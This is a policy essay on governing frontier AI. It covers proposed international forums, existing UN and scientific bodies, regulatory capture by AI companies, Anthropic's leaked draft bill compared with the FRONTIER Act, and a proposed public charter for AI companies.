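Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an international body in the *Financial Times* on 1 July 2026, the day Anthropic's restricted models returned. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes the main passage. The United States would lead the forum, which would set accepted standards and provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks". It would also make AI available to nations and companies "that participate and follow the rules". Altman wrote that it could "serve as a governance mechanism over the labs" and protect them from commercial pressure to race unsafely.

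Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* describes the plan in stronger terms, with the forum certifying countries, companies and safety standards, and using access to both markets and frontier models as leverage.

Access to models and access to markets would give the forum leverage over different members. A country without a frontier developer might accept rules in return for access to the best models. That offer would mean little to Google or Anthropic, which build their own. To discipline a developer, the forum's member governments would have to keep its products out of their markets, and each would need a national law to do that.

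Altman named aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as models. In all three, public authorities make the main decisions. Only states belong to the IAEA, and its inspectors enter private nuclear plants under agreements with governments. Altman likewise writes that "citizens and their elected representatives must make the rules" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The forum would include government representatives, independent experts and others, but the passages Reece quotes don't give companies a vote.

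Altman and OpenAI have varied on China's place in their proposals. In 2024 Altman wanted an American-led coalition to keep ahead of authoritarian states, and Fortune (2024) reports that he cited the organisation that manages internet domain names as a possible model. At a summit in India in February 2026 he said the world might need "something like an IAEA", according to Outlook India's *Altman Calls For Global AI Regulator* (2026). In May OpenAI supported an American-led body that would include China, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Express Tribune (2026). A month later Altman raised the idea with G7 leaders. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* quotes OpenAI's Chris Lehane as describing a forum for "the different democratic countries".

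A forum of democracies would be easier to start, but the developers most likely to ignore its standards might be outside it. Including China would make the standards more useful but much harder to agree on.

SiliconANGLE considers enforcement the open question because inspectors cannot examine a model in training as they would an aircraft or a uranium enrichment plant. It also cites analysts at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, who thought the G7 should accept the industry's help with standards only if the resulting agreement was enforceable.

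Even a country that followed all the forum's rules could lose the promised access through an order like the one against Anthropic in June, unless Washington also limited its own power to impose export controls. Altman can offer OpenAI's products, but he cannot commit the United States to that limit.

### The three proposed institutions and what exists

The scientific panel that Bremmer and Suleyman wanted now has two rough equivalents. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, and the United States voted against the appointments. Members serve as individuals, so an expert who works for a company may join but doesn't represent the company. The panel assesses evidence and cannot make rules.

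The International AI Safety Report, which is separate from the UN panel, grew out of the first international summit on AI safety in 2023, and its second full edition came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, led by Yoshua Bengio, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members to its advisory panel. Company staff can comment on drafts, but companies have no seat on the advisory panel and no vote on the text.

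Companies have a more visible place in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), it was the first international AI forum in which all 193 UN members sat alongside companies, researchers and civil society. Companies are invited to join the discussion but do not sign an agreement. The next session is due in New York in May 2027.

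The arms-control regime has made less progress. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, with another exchange due by November. Beijing called the latter the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments talk directly, without the third party that Bremmer and Suleyman wanted. Companies have no seat of their own, although each government will need their technical knowledge to explain an incident.

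No institution yet resembles the proposed Geotechnology Stability Board, which could have ordered the removal of a dangerous model. The nearest is an international network of government AI institutes, including those of Britain and the United States, which compares testing methods. It cannot order a model's removal, and companies are not members. The institutions built since 2023 follow Bremmer and Suleyman's plan most closely on research and discussion and hardly at all on enforcement, and none of them includes companies as signatories.

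### Chinese developers and countries without one

A Chinese company's signature is hard to interpret because the state can order the company to sign, or later to break its promise. Other countries would still need assurances from the Chinese government. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, but in March 2025 METR did not count it among the companies with published safety policies. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also signed safety commitments at home through an industry alliance linked to the government.

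INTELSAT handled this difference between political systems fairly well. The People's Republic of China joined in August 1977, after Taiwan's government had withdrawn. The treaty did not require a Signatory to be independent of its state, so a government ministry and a private company such as Comsat could sit in the same meeting. Each state remained responsible for finding a replacement if its Signatory failed. A similar AI agreement could name the Chinese developers as Signatories without assuming that they could refuse their government.

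But INTELSAT faced little competition, since the Soviet Union's rival system, Intersputnik, stayed small. China's AI industry is a much stronger competitor, and several of its developers release models that anyone can download. China also proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. A government that disliked the terms of an American-led forum could turn to Chinese models instead, which weakens the threat of withholding access.

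Most countries have no frontier developer to nominate. Bremmer and Suleyman warned that such countries' access to advanced AI would depend on their relations with a few powerful companies and states. Brookings paraphrased UN Secretary-General António Guterres as calling for "locked-in access for developing countries" at the Geneva meeting.

INTELSAT let countries that built no satellites take part as users. Each country had a vote in the Assembly, and its Signatory could invest as little as 0.05% of the capital. Five small Signatories from one region could share a governor however little traffic they carried, though the treaty allowed at most five such governors. An AI body could adapt this by giving a seat to a country's public cloud provider or to the ministry that buys its AI models.

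A seat alone would not guarantee a small country access to the models. For that, it would need a contract with the developer and a treaty promise from the developer's government not to block the service without notice or good reason. That government would probably insist on an exception for national security, so the country would also need time to switch to another supplier.

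## Regulatory capture and democratic legitimacy

A company with a seat in a rule-making body can use it to share what it knows or to weaken the rules. Critics call the latter regulatory capture, though people use the term for conduct ranging from bribery to friendly meetings. A separate objection is that private firms may have no right to vote on rules that protect other people, even if every company behaves well.

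### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, argues that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits it. Companies want governments to keep out new competitors, fix prices or pay subsidies, and they can offer politicians the votes and money they need. A few companies that each stand to gain millions from a rule will organise to get it, while millions of customers who each lose a little will not organise to stop it. Stigler gives the example of truck weight limits in the 1930s, when American states tended to allow heavier trucks where railways had less to fear from their competition.

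Stigler's account makes it easy to suspect any rule that a company likes, even if the public likes it too. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They count regulation as captured only if the industry, through its own "intent and action", repeatedly turns it away from the public interest and towards the industry's. Anyone who alleges capture must therefore say what the public interest required and show that policy moved away from it, and that the industry wanted this and helped to cause it. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, in which the public would be better off without the regulation, from weak capture, in which the regulation still does more good than harm, but less good than it could.

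For AI, the hardest part of this test is defining the public interest. In 17 interviews for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), AI policy experts named 14 different goals for regulation, including innovation, legal certainty and harm prevention. A rule that sacrifices one of these goals for another may look like capture to people who care most about the first.

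Companies can gain influence through lobbying, officials' dependence on them for information, and a shared outlook, which leave different evidence and need different remedies. Lobbying includes private meetings, campaign donations and draft bills, and the law requires companies to disclose some of it. Companies can also gain influence without spending money if officials can judge a model only by its developer's tests, because the developer then chooses much of what they see. Disclosure rules for lobbying do not help an agency that has no testers of its own. A shared outlook is the hardest to detect, because an official who admires technology executives, or hopes to work for one, may sincerely agree with them. Waiting periods before officials join the industry address career incentives, but officials may still admire its executives.

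### What researchers have found about AI

In January and February 2024, before any of the current frontier AI laws applied, Wei and colleagues interviewed congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, but nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems and solutions officials consider. Direct advocacy came up in 13 interviews, influence through academic research in 10, and companies' control of information in 9. Most experts did not believe that companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak rules, or none, than about strict rules that kept out competitors, which only three interviews covered.

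These are informed opinions from a small sample, and some are out of date. One expert said that developers had yet to sell their products successfully, which is no longer true, and so doubted that they were using regulation to protect their market position. The study is more useful as a list of ways companies might influence policy than as a measure of how much they do.

More recent evidence gives some reason to doubt that companies overwhelm officials with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 American proposals and requests for information about AI. At equal length, comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as comments from businesses. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses did. Tran and colleagues therefore found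 little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone.

That finding doesn't rule out capture by companies through other means. A citation count measures neither the quality of a comment nor its effect on officials, and companies can make their case in private. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual businesses, so companies may leave the detailed arguments to them.

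In *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are much more pessimistic, describing AI companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. They searched news articles about major AI events and identified 27 patterns of corporate capture. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* compares these patterns with the methods of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News coverage can show that companies used these methods, but it is much weaker evidence that policy changed as a result, which Carpenter and Moss's test requires.

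### Money on several sides

Industry employed 85% of the lobbyists who worked on AI in Washington in 2023, according to a count that Wei and colleagues cite. Federal disclosures for 2025 show that Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying on all subjects, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each.

Much larger sums went into the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state AI laws, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million committed by backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Meta put $65 million into its own campaign over AI but later took back $25 million, according to a journalist's report quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft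 Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

This spending suggests that AI companies don't share a single interest. A strict federal law might please Anthropic and alarm Meta, so however Congress voted, critics could point to a company that had spent money seeking that result. The spending also shows only that companies tried to influence policy, not that they succeeded. Democrats, who have mostly resisted overriding state AI laws, won both chambers of Congress in November despite the money spent against those state laws.

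### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft federal bill, which *Politico* published in October 2026, is a good test of these definitions because outsiders can compare the company's private request with its public positions and with a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July. The draft would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents. The table compares the two bills, taking the FRONTIER Act's terms from the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) by Rep. Trahan's office and most of the draft's terms from CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

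| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that justifies a halt | An imminent risk of 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion or more in property damage | An imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage |
| Who can halt a model | The commerce secretary, whose order a court can then review | A federal judge in Washington, if the Commerce Department asks |
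| Outside evaluators | Need a licence from the Commerce Department | Must register with the Commerce Department; companies may pay them if the fee doesn't depend on the result |
| State laws | Bars new state obligations on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overrides state and local rules on the same three subjects |

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the draft in a statement that thezvi reproduces. He said the draft turned a framework Anthropic published in June into legislative language and took its risk threshold from California law. He argued that the power to halt a model is substantial enough that a court should guard against its abuse, as long as the court can act quickly in an emergency. He also said that the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place, and that Congress should override state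 laws only narrowly and in return for a strong national standard.

Critics thought the draft failed Anthropic's own standard. In its June framework, the company had opposed overriding state laws unless federal rules met or exceeded the framework's strongest proposals. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, considered the draft weaker than that framework and, in places, weaker than existing state laws, according to comments collected by thezvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, objected that the draft seemed to stop states from suspending a dangerous model while making it very hard for the federal government to do so. He complained that a judge would have to consider the harm a halt would do to the developer, but that the text listed no considerations in favor of a halt.

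Charlie Bullock of LawAI was kinder, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and preferring its rules on auditors' access to information to those in the FRONTIER Act. But he found the draft weaker on emergency shutdowns and on the government's power to write detailed rules. He also warned that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least troublesome audit, the problem that arises whenever a company chooses and pays its own evaluator.

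On 18 October, two days after the leak, Cimino promised changes. According to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026), a Russian news report, he conceded that the wording on state laws was not precise enough. Anthropic would also reconsider the risk thresholds, clarify how the government could block a model and propose measures to stop companies from seeking out lenient evaluators. The same report describes an opposing complaint from David Sacks, who formerly oversaw AI policy at the White House. He argued that the draft's lower threshold for counting a system as a frontier model could affect much of Silicon Valley and hurt start-ups.

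### Was it an attempt at capture?

Congress has not passed the draft, so policy has not changed and Carpenter and Moss's test for capture is not met. The draft could still be an attempt at capture, depending partly on what it is compared with. It would have added national duties compared with having no comprehensive federal law, but it would have made a dangerous model harder to stop, and its evaluators less accountable, than the FRONTIER Act would.

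Some of the criticised terms are poor evidence against Anthropic in particular. The FRONTIER Act has almost the same threshold of 50 people or $1 billion. It also prevents other federal agencies from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A proposal to override state laws was also in Congress before the leak. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes this proposal, which Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. Bullock (2026) judged in *Congress Should Do Something* that it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode state laws so broadly.

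The rule that only a court can halt a model is stronger evidence, because it departs from the FRONTIER Act in the companies' favour. Anthropic plainly promoted the rule, but the company's intent is open to dispute. The government had ordered it to restrict two models that June without publishing its reasons, and the Pentagon had punished it earlier in the year. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) describes an inverse of capture, in which the regulator becomes the threat, and cites abrupt changes in American AI policy as a reason not to assume that the government's goals align with safety. A judge could protect the public as well as Anthropic from an official who used a safety law to punish a critic.

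The FRONTIER Act offers some protection against abuse without making the government wait for a judge. Provisional orders expire after 45 days and final orders after 90, and the commerce secretary must justify the restriction at a hearing. Anthropic could have asked for stronger safeguards of this kind. Fear of retaliation also does little to explain why Anthropic's draft would not require evaluators to have a licence. On both points, the draft favoured developers more than its stated purpose required. This makes an attempt at weak capture plausible but doesn't prove that Anthropic intended it.

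Ramzanali and Lenhart found the episode unremarkable by the standards of technology lobbying, and drafting legislation is a normal way for companies to take part in politics. The secrecy is harder to defend, because Anthropic promised to revise the text only after a leak let outsiders read it. If Congress required members to publish the draft bills that companies give them, critics could make the same comparison every time. Later researchers could also tell more easily whether legislators had copied a company's wording or reached the same view independently.

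### Should companies vote on public rules?

The objection from democratic legitimacy is that people who bear a risk should have a say over it, but companies answer to their owners and not to those people, so a company's vote over public rules is not justified. This objection applies regardless of anyone's motives.

Political theorists often defend the "all-affected principle", which holds that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. Its main difficulty is that a dangerous model could affect almost everyone on Earth, and most of them cannot vote in the country that regulates it. The principle also gives companies some claim to be heard, since rules affect their staff and investors. But having a say can mean a right to comment, to challenge a decision in court or to vote. The principle doesn't settle which of these rights each group should have, or whether a developer that creates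 a risk should have as much say as the people exposed to it.

The premise about owners needs some qualification for AI. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, which are allowed to weigh a public purpose against profit. A trust chooses most of Anthropic's board, and a nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI. These arrangements limit investors' power without giving it to the public. A citizen who thinks Anthropic has taken too great a risk cannot vote out its directors, and generally only shareholders can sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's purpose.

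The conclusion is strongest against a vote that can decide or block a rule. It is much weaker against a signature, because a company that signs a promise restricts its own conduct and doesn't take a decision away from anyone else. The conclusion also doesn't support leaving companies alone. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses Philip Pettit's idea of non-domination, under which nobody should have unchecked power to interfere in other people's lives. A developer that sets its own risk thresholds decides how much danger strangers must accept, and those strangers can't challenge the decision. Rost rated six existing arrangements, including the EU's AI Act and developers' voluntary commitments, and found that legitimacy and non-domination were the most consistently strained. He was the only rater and presents the pattern as a hypothesis.

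### Expertise, a state veto and balancing seats

If only the companies understand the technology, as defenders of company seats argue, that is a reason to hear from them and perhaps to compel them to give evidence. It is not a reason to give them votes, since courts hear expert witnesses without letting them vote on the verdict. An engineer at a developer may know best how often a model helps with a dangerous task, but has no special authority on whether society should accept that frequency, which is a question of values. An expert told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue over technical details, where officials are at a disadvantage. Another warned that this can exclude groups with a stake in the outcome. Giving companies votes on technical standards alone would reduce the problem only if somebody else decided which questions were technical.

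Bremmer and Suleyman reply that states would keep a veto. This improves legitimacy where voters can remove the government that holds the veto and that government is independent of the companies. But a veto can only block proposals that reach a decision, so it cannot bring back a stricter option that companies persuaded everyone to leave off the agenda. Wei's experts mentioned agenda-setting more than any other form of influence. A veto also gives no say to people in countries that don't have one.

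Another remedy is to give seats to unions and civil society groups. The private security industry's association gives seats to civil society, and FINRA gives them to public governors. The voting rule matters as much as the number of seats. Suppose companies, governments and civil society each hold four seats on a 12-member board. The companies could block a rule by themselves if it needed three-quarters of the votes, or nine, but they would need an ally if it needed only two-thirds, or eight.

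Groups given seats to balance the companies also need money and access. A union representative without technical staff may have to rely on the companies' account of their own models, and an advocacy group that takes grants from developers may hesitate to oppose them. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding and more technical expertise for civil society. Even well-funded groups answer to their members or donors rather than the whole public, so the legitimacy objection applies to their votes too, though they usually have less to gain financially from a weak rule. Bangladesh's garment unions had more power than a board seat alone would have given them, because they could take a brand to arbitration.

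### Smaller and open-source developers

Stigler's theory predicts that large companies will support rules that their smaller competitors cannot afford. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois law that requires annual audits. *Here's why Anthropic and OpenAI are on board with Illinois safety testing*, an article reposted on SoylentNews, reports that Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez said the law's requirements mirrored tests that leading developers already did voluntarily. It suggests that such rules could be easy for the largest companies to follow and harder for smaller ones. But a trade group that counts Google and Apple among its members opposed the law, so not all large companies saw it as protection from smaller competitors.

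Fixed costs are the main reason for concern. A hypothetical audit costing $2 million a year would take 0.4% of revenue from a company earning $500 million and 20% from one earning $10 million. Europe's data protection law gives some evidence of this. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, studied more than 27,000 websites and found that, after enforcement began in 2018, websites were more likely to drop small technology suppliers than large ones. Concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, although the overall change faded by the end of that year.

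Size thresholds can prevent much of this. The FRONTIER Act's audits apply only to developers with revenue above $50 million that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Continuous outside assessment begins at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them. Baker Botts reports that Anthropic's June framework would cover only companies that develop very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. A start-up that can't afford the audit is very unlikely to meet these conditions. The entry-barrier objection is therefore weak against these two proposals, but stronger against a rule with no size limit or a code that customers expect every supplier to sign.

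Thresholds don't solve a different problem for open-source developers, who cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it. If only companies that keep their models on their own servers negotiated the rules, they might agree on a duty to recall dangerous models, which would in effect prohibit open release. Such a duty could still be justified for a model that was dangerous enough. But the developers it would exclude, and the people who use their models, should be able to argue against it before it is final, and an agreement among current market leaders doesn't guarantee them that chance.

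### A public charter

Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic representative from Washington state, has proposed a National AI Charter Act that would make companies obtain the public's permission to operate, rather than asking them to consent to rules. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority would approve smaller ones. Every charter would need renewal after ten years. Jayapal released the proposal on 1 October as a framework and has not introduced it as a bill.

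The conditions go well beyond safety tests. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release, and inspectors could order an emergency shutdown directly. Executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. A company could own AI systems or the infrastructure that runs them, but not both. States could adopt stricter protections, whereas Anthropic's draft would override several state protections.

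The charter would also put a union representative, a public-interest advocate and a technical safety specialist on each company's board, without giving companies seats in public bodies. This answers the legitimacy objection more directly than a balanced rule-making body does, because people other than the owners would help make decisions about risk before a model existed. The framework as described doesn't specify the size of the boards, so the owners' directors might still outvote the new members.

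A charter could make capture worse in one respect, because a company whose survival depended on a vote in Congress every ten years would have a strong reason to fund campaigns, and members could demand favours in return for their votes. Until 1838, a bank in New York needed a charter from the state legislature, and politicians often gave charters to their allies. The state then let any group that met published conditions open a bank. Jayapal's plan is modelled on national banks, but they get their charters from a federal agency, whereas the plan would have Congress decide on the largest companies.

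Small companies would also fare worse than under the FRONTIER Act, since they too would need a charter, though theirs would come from the new authority. The framework doesn't define "AI company", so it could cover both the developer that trained a model and a start-up that adapts it. Congress could still require public permission but avoid many of these problems by limiting charters to frontier developers, writing the conditions into law and leaving approval to an agency whose decisions a court could review.
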